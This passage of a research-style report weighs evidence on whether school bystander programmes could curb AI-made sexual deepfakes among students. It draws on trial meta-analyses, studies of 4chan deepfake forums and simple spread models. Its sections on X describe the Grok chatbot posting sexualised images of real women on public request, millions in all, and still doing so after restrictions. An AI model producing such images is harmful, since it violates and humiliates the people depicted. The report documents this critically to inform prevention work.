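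A larger set of trials supports a modest reduction in sexual violence. *Assessment of Psychosocial Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence During Adolescence* (Piolanti, Jouriles and Foran, 2022) combined 20 randomised trials covering 37,294 adolescents. The odds ratio was 0.83 for committing sexual violence (interval 0.73 to 0.95, 12 trials) and 0.87 for experiencing it (0.78 to 0.98, 16 trials). If 6% of students would otherwise commit sexual violence, an odds ratio of 0.83 means about 10 fewer perpetrators per 1,000 students, compared with 13 fewer in Green Dot's fourth year.

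The Campbell review's later estimate of 0.10 also converts to an odds ratio of about 0.83, so the two reviews found the same average effect. Piolanti and colleagues could distinguish it from zero because they had 12 trials instead of four.

This doesn't show that bystander training caused the effect, because many of the 20 programmes taught something else. Piolanti and colleagues found the strongest effect in school programmes for students aged 15 and over (odds ratio 0.72). That result comes from three trials. Judging by their list of studies, two tested self-defence training for girls, in Malawi and the United States. The third tested Coaching Boys Into Men. The 0.72 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what bystander lessons would achieve in a school.

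Most trials are also poorly designed to detect the effect bystander programmes are meant to have. Gaffney and colleagues point out that the perpetration figures describe the participants' own behaviour. If a trained student stops an untrained classmate from assaulting someone, the benefit doesn't appear in these figures. In the 12 studies that randomly assigned individuals, the comparison group might also have benefited, since trained and untrained students often attended the same parties.

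A trial that surveys whole schools avoids this problem. The largest such trial, Green Dot, is the best evidence for an effect that spreads through a school, but it is missing from both reviews. The Campbell review left Green Dot out of its pooled figures because the researchers had surveyed entire schools, whose students changed from year to year. Piolanti and colleagues accepted only trials that followed the same students, and Green Dot is not among the 20 they included.

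The larger review by Porat and colleagues provides a stronger case that bystander programmes fail. Among its bystander studies that measured perpetration, the average effect was 0.02, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.06. Even this narrow interval around zero can include a meaningful reduction, because standardised differences make changes in rare behaviour look tiny. When researchers record perpetration as yes or no, a fall from 6.28% to 4.97%, as in Green Dot's fourth year, is only 0.05 standard deviations. Halving a rate of 6% would be about 0.13. On that scale, the review is evidence against bystander programmes halving sexual violence on average, but a reduction of a fifth remains just about possible.

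Individual programmes can do better than the average. *Impacts of GlobalConsent, a Web-Based Social Norms Edutainment Program* reports a randomised trial with 793 university men in Vietnam. Those who took an online course based on social norms were less likely to report sexually violent behaviour afterwards than those who took a different course, and more likely to report stepping in as bystanders. This is encouraging for norm programmes, especially because the trial took place outside the United States, where 25 of the 27 studies in the Campbell review were done. In *Preventing sexual violence at universities takes more than piecemeal education*, Marshall, Ison and Giles (2026) complain that Australian universities also have to rely on evidence that is often American. But the Vietnamese participants were adult men, and one trial with them cannot show that teenagers would respond the same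 way.

### Why intentions rise more than actions

Part of the gap between effects on intentions and effects on actions arises because students can step in only if they see abuse. In Thorn's late-2025 survey, 7% of teenagers had knowingly seen a deepfake nude of another young person. Suppose a programme raises the share of students who intend to step in from 40% to 60%, and all of them do so whenever they see an image. In a school of 1,000 students, 200 more would intend to step in, but only 14 more would do so, because only 70 would ever see an image. The effect would be 0.41 standard deviations on intentions and 0.08 on actions.

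Students do break such promises, though. A survey question describes the situation clearly and carries no risk, unlike an incident in a real chat.

Researchers know little about what happens at the moment when a bystander could intervene. *What Do We Know About Proximal Factors Influencing Bystander Intervention*, a 2026 debate paper, criticizes the whole field for this and explains that most studies ask people to remember past incidents or to rate how likely they would be to act. It recommends surveying people close to the event, for example to learn how drinking affects their response. A similar study of students could ask them each evening whether they had seen an abusive image that day and what they did.

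Changing students' attitudes may still help to change their behaviour, despite the weak correlation that Porat and colleagues found between studies' effects on ideas and their effects on behaviour. Each study measures its effect on behaviour imprecisely, and random error pulls a correlation towards zero. For example, if the true correlation were 0.5, but a fifth of the variation in the behaviour results and four-fifths of the variation in the results on ideas were real, the observed correlation would be about 0.2. However, a school cannot assume that better answers from its students about abuse mean that it has reduced abuse.

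### Effects that fade and effects that build up

Several effects faded within months. Stepping in fell back among the high school athletes within a year, and sexual violence in the South African programme was almost back to its starting level after six months. The pooled figures for stepping in and intentions also fell, but they are weaker evidence of fading because the early and late results came from different studies. The drop from 0.27 to 0.12 could be due to chance.

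Other effects appeared only after repetition. Green Dot's effect on sexual violence emerged in the third year, and KiVa's effects in the Netherlands became clear after two years. A program's effect can fade after one year of sessions and still grow when the sessions are repeated. Suppose that one year of sessions prevents 10 cases of abuse per 1,000 students, and that this benefit halves each year afterward. A school that repeats the sessions every year would prevent 15 cases per 1,000 students in the second year, 17.5 in the third and eventually almost 20. If it stopped the sessions, the benefit would halve every year.

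This simple model doesn't fully explain Green Dot, which showed no benefit at first. Still, a survey taken a few weeks after a single assembly cannot measure the effect of a programme that runs for several years.

Kettrey and colleagues suggest booster sessions before six months have passed, which is sensible, although their review did not test whether boosters work. A four-year high school also loses about a quarter of its students each year, so four years after the last session, no student who attended it is still there. The programme's effect at the school could then survive only if older students had passed the norm on to younger ones.

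Few studies have tested whether the effects last. The Green Dot researchers followed students after they left school but compared only their attitudes. Gaffney and colleagues say that effects beyond one year still need study. Piolanti and colleagues found no link between effect size and length of follow-up, which might suggest that effects last. But they compared different programmes with each other, and they left out results beyond two years because so few trials had any. Bezerra and colleagues found that 14 of 23 studies of bystander programmes against bullying reported no follow-up, and only one of the others had a follow-up as long as a year.

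### Self-reports, missing studies and developers

Of the 21 randomised trials in the Campbell review, 20 relied on participants' own reports, which can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Reports from others, such as classmates in KiVa's first trial, would be a useful check.

The average effect may also look too large if studies with negative results went unpublished. None of the 11 early results for stepping in was negative, which is a little suspicious because chance alone should occasionally make a weak programme look harmful. Statistical checks found no clear sign that negative studies were missing, and correcting for one possibly missing study left the average almost unchanged, at 0.28. However, such checks can easily miss a problem when there are only 11 studies.

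Piolanti and colleagues excluded unpublished work, so their average may be somewhat too favourable, although their own checks did not detect any bias. The Campbell review, by contrast, included an unpublished master's thesis in which students who took a bystander programme had less empathy for victims immediately afterwards than the comparison group (−0.44). A published trial found a large improvement in empathy after six months (0.68). The thesis was small, and its result may be wrong.

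Kettrey and colleagues rated 17 of the 21 randomised trials at high risk of other kinds of bias, usually because the researchers had developed the programme or worked closely with those who had. This can affect results even when developers are honest, because they choose which outcomes to measure and, as with Green Dot, may supervise delivery closely.

KiVa lowered the odds of being bullied by 32% in its developers' first trial, but by only 13% in a later, large trial in England and Wales. The trials also differed in country and pupils' ages, so developer involvement may explain only part of the drop. Still, a school considering a programme tested only by its developers should expect a smaller effect than the published one.

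## Whether the effects would carry over to AI-made abuse

No trial has tested a school bystander programme on AI-made sexual images. The Cork lesson comes closest, but its participants were adults. Whether an effect like Green Dot's would carry over depends partly on whether a school wants to prevent the making or the sharing of images, because bystanders have far more opportunity to influence sharing.

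### Making an image without a witness

Green Dot's methods all require a bystander who knows something is happening. A student can put a classmate's photo through a nudify tool while alone, and about a quarter of the people in Thorn's small 2024 sample who had made such images never showed them to anyone.

Friends may have a chance to stop a student from making a sexual image of someone with AI if he mentions the idea first, asks them for a photo to use or acts on a dare. Fear of what they would think may also stop him, but it will matter less if he plans to keep the image to himself.

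A stranger may also make the fake. A student without an AI tool can post a classmate's photo on a forum and ask someone there to do it. The school's norms don't influence the stranger, though they could still influence the student who asks.

Suppose a school can expect two incidents a year of students making AI-generated sexual abuse material, and a programme cuts that rate by 20%, about as much as Green Dot reduced sexual violence in its fourth year. If incidents are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one in a year would fall from about 86% to about 80%.

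The programme would prevent about two incidents every five years, which is worthwhile, but the school would still have at least one incident in most years. The school also could not tell from its own incident count whether the programme worked, because about 22% of years would still have three or more. In a small school that expects one incident every five years, the same cut would lower the chance of at least one incident in a given year from about 18% to 15%.

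The example assumes that the programme reaches the students who make images, which no trial has shown. Incidents may also not be independent, because one case can give other students the idea. They would then cluster in fewer years, making a year without any more likely than the formula implies.

### What viewers think they are seeing

Once the maker shares an image, other people can act. The ten makers interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* most often sent images directly to the target, to her friends or family, or to their own friends in private group chats. Ten people who agreed to an interview cannot represent all makers, but in each of these cases someone else sees the image, and some of the people who see it care about the target.

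A bystander who believes an AI-made image is real may blame the girl for taking it. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of research on image-based abuse, reports that bystanders were less likely to step in when the target had taken the picture herself. A bystander who knows the image is fake may instead decide that nobody has been hurt. Teaching students to spot fakes would correct the first mistake but could encourage the second, so a lesson needs to deal with both.

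In principle, a fake should attract less blame than a leaked nude, but some onlookers blame the target for posting any photo at all. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of sexual images that people made on X with its chatbot, Grok, found users asking why a woman had put a photo of herself online. The original photos included a professional portrait and a picture of a woman in a wedding dress. A school could answer this blame in advance by pointing out that students can't avoid having their picture taken for the yearbook.

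The emotion a lesson appeals to may matter too. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, another review, describes a study of how online audiences responded to sexual deepfakes, in which anger was more strongly associated with stepping in than guilt was. Although this is only an association, it is a reason for lessons to focus on what the maker did to the target rather than on making students feel guilty for having seen the picture.

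Some of the practical skills should transfer well. Comforting the target and telling an adult involve much the same actions whether a boy used a camera or a nudify tool. Distraction transfers badly. A student can interrupt harassment in a corridor by drawing the target away, but changing the subject in a group chat leaves the image on everyone's phone.

### How much less forwarding would help

A programme might achieve more against sharing than against making, as a second invented example shows. Suppose five people receive an image from its maker, and each viewer passes it on to an average of 0.9 others. Each round of forwarding is smaller than the last, so the total levels off at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 viewers. If a programme cuts forwarding by 20%, each viewer passes the image to an average of 0.72 others, and the total falls to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 18.

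If each viewer passes the image to 1.5 others, the same cut lowers that to 1.2. Each round of forwarding is still larger than the one before, until too few people are left who haven't seen the image. The figures in the bottom row come from a standard epidemic formula, applied to a school of 1,000 students who forward to each other at random.

| Average number of people each viewer sends it to | Viewers without the programme | Viewers after a 20% cut in forwarding |
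|---|---|---|
| 0.9, falling to 0.72 | About 50 | About 18 |
| 1.5, falling to 1.2 | About 590 of 1,000 | About 330 of 1,000 |

The cut therefore prevents more views in the second case, but the image still spreads through the school, and the target still has to face hundreds of people who have seen it. A programme can prevent school-wide spread only if each viewer already forwards the image to about one other person on average, or if staff can also slow forwarding in other ways, such as by acting on the first evening.

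The top row is calculated as if nobody receives the image twice, so the real totals would be somewhat lower. Both rows are calculated as if all viewers forward the image at the same rate, but an average of 0.9 forwards per viewer could also mean that one viewer in ten sends it to nine people and the rest send it to nobody. In that case, a programme that reached only the viewers who send it to nobody would not reduce the totals. The 20% figure comes from Green Dot, where forwarding was not measured.

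Cutting the audience from 50 to 18 also wouldn't reduce the harm to the target by the same 64%. The first five viewers may include her closest friends or a former boyfriend, whose opinions matter more to her than the fiftieth viewer's. She also can't know how many people have the image, so she may suspect everyone. Classmates who never see the image can still taunt her, gossip about her or shun her, which Villa-Henao and colleagues count among the responses that make this kind of abuse worse.

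When fewer students see an image, there are also fewer who might report it. If each viewer has a 5% chance of telling an adult, the chance that at least one does is about 92% with 50 viewers and 60% with 18. A school that discourages forwarding should therefore also encourage reporting, or it may hear about fewer of the incidents that remain.

### A forum that rewards the makers

Norm correction needs a disapproving majority, and two studies of the anonymous forum 4chan looked at groups that seem to lack one. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from threads devoted to fake sexual images of real people, mainly celebrities. About 7.7% of the posts contained praise and 1.3% contained criticism. The share containing moral objections is probably below 1.3%, since the study does not separate them from complaints about picture quality.

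People who object there can expect little support. One user complained that a well-known maker was breaking the rules but that moderators "have been banning people who report him". Another replied that the moderators did nothing. These are only two users' impressions, but anyone who believed either would have little reason to report.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another part of the forum, where users post a photo and ask others to make a fake from it. They found 16,876 requests in 41 days, and about 23% received an image. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for fakes of people the researchers' software did not recognise as public figures. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that users target people in their own social circles. Some clearly do, but the figure must also include strangers whose photos users found online.

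Just 61 regular makers posted about a fifth of the fake images and videos, and some gained a reputation that attracted more requests. Some also asked requesters for the target's name and how they knew her. Cui and colleagues found that requests peaked when the most active maker opened new threads, and concluded that he increased demand. He may have, but the new threads could also have drawn requests that people would otherwise have posted elsewhere.

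This is similar to what Roots tried to do with well-connected students, except that the admired members encourage abuse and teach others how to commit it. Medeiros and colleagues could follow 172 named users who posted fakes. Of these, 71 had started in another role, usually by joining the general discussion, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who gave instructions before they made their first image. The researchers don't report how many users had the same contact but never made a fake, so the study can't show that the teaching led people to make them.

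These studies suggest that norm correction would fail on the forum. A student who takes a classmate's photo to such a forum can also find approval that he would not get from most of his year group. The studies do not show that the forum's norms caused the abuse, because people who already want such images will look for a place that welcomes them.

Outside pressure has not clearly reduced the posting and requesting of sexual deepfakes online. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and about a week later one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares fake sexual images with other kinds of pornography on three remaining sites, including 4chan. Posts and requests for fakes rose more than the trend in other pornography predicted. On one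 site the rise began before either event, so they can't be its only cause. Schools should still expect that, for some time, students will be able to find strangers willing to make fakes.

### Public requests to Grok

On X, even the making of the images was public. From late December 2025, users replied to photos by asking Grok to undress the people in them, and the chatbot posted the results in the same conversation. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. AI Forensics collected 50,000 image requests for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) and found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post. The target and her followers could often see the exchange.

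Witnesses alone were therefore not enough to stop the abuse, and some joined in. *Follow-Up*, by the software company Copyleaks, describes conversations in which one user asked for a fairly mild image and others then asked for more explicit versions. It gives examples but no count, so this may not be typical.

Objecting could also make things worse. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that after Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, protested on X about images of herself, many copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. This is a single case, and Yukari was the target, not an onlooker. But it suggests that schools should not expect targets to confront their abusers, especially in front of an audience that might enjoy it.

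*Echoes of Norms* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how bystanders react when someone else objects, though it concerns online hate and the objector was a chatbot. The bot's replies had subtle and sometimes contradictory effects. Some bystanders treated its reply as guidance, while others let it replace their own response or reacted against it. Replies that appealed to reason worked better than emotional ones, which suggests that a student who objects should give a reason, even if she is angry. Her friends might listen to her more than participants listened to the bot.

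Objections had more effect on X when they reached people who could restrict the tool. French ministers reported the platform to prosecutors, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced measures to stop users from putting real people in revealing clothes. But CIR found that Grok's separate website still allowed such images after the 9 January restriction.

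*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, all from February and March 2026, after both changes. In 1,526 of them (about 3%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. There are no comparable figures from before the changes, so the study can't show how much the changes helped. It also did not examine how onlookers replied, so it can't show how many objected or whether their objections discouraged anyone.

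Of the 839 users responsible for the abuse, 170 had done it more than once, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. If image-making in schools is similarly concentrated, a programme could improve the behaviour of most students and still fail to prevent much of the abuse. Finding and stopping the few repeat makers would then matter more, and classmates could help most by reporting them.

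### Fakes that are not sexual

Students can also use generative AI to humiliate someone without sexual content, for example by making a video in which a classmate wets himself or a teacher makes a racist remark. CIR found that in one hour of Grok requests, about 98% of those about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Many users asked Grok to make men look fat, childish or ridiculous, or to turn them into ethnic caricatures. A school that asks only about fake nudes may therefore overlook some of the ways boys are abused.

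Students may be slower to see funny or non-sexual deepfakes as abuse. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* reports that people held platforms less responsible for deepfakes when the content was funny, and tended to shift responsibility for non-sexual deepfakes away from themselves. Fewer students may disapprove of a joke video than of a fake nude, particularly if the video mocks an unpopular teacher. A school should therefore ask students about joke videos separately before it puts up posters saying that most students disapprove of such videos, because that may not be true.

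Bystanders can prevent much of the harm from some AI-made abuse by quickly saying that it is fake. For example, a fake recording of a teacher making a racist remark does most of its damage if people believe it. Saying that it is fake is not enough with a fake nude, or with a video meant to make a classmate look ridiculous, because these can do harm even when viewers know they are fake.

### The case for transfer and the case against

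The best argument that the effects would carry over is that AI changes how a student makes the image but not why classmates laugh at it, pass it on or stay silent. Among younger children, KiVa's effect seems to have extended to online bullying. Most teenagers in Thorn's survey already saw fake nudes as harmful, so a school can truthfully show students that this is the majority view. Unlike most users of X, students who receive an image of a classmate often know her and will see her the next day. And because each person who receives an image can forward it to several others, even a modest drop in forwarding could greatly reduce the audience for some images.

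The best argument that the effects would not carry over starts with age, because KiVa's results were much weaker among teenagers. Green Dot did reduce sexual violence in high schools, but those acts usually required the offender and the victim to be in the same place, often with other people nearby beforehand. A student can use a nudify tool without being near the victim, and so quickly and easily that he can act on an impulse before he thinks about anyone's opinion. One student can also harm many girls this way, so a programme that persuades most students may still fail to prevent a large share of the abuse.

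Another problem is that Green Dot showed no benefit until its third year, while the tools change much faster. Videos already made up about a third of the fake material that Cui and colleagues collected in early 2026. A lesson about how particular apps work could be out of date before the programme has had time to affect the school. A lesson against humiliating classmates would stay relevant longer, but students would have to recognise that it applies to a tool they had never seen.

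The programmes' effects seem more likely than not to carry over to forwarding among students who know the target, though the evidence is still mostly indirect. They probably would not carry over to making images in private, because the programmes' main method depends on someone seeing what is happening. A trial that combined making and forwarding in one score could miss a real benefit if a programme reduced the number of people who saw each image but not the number of images students made.
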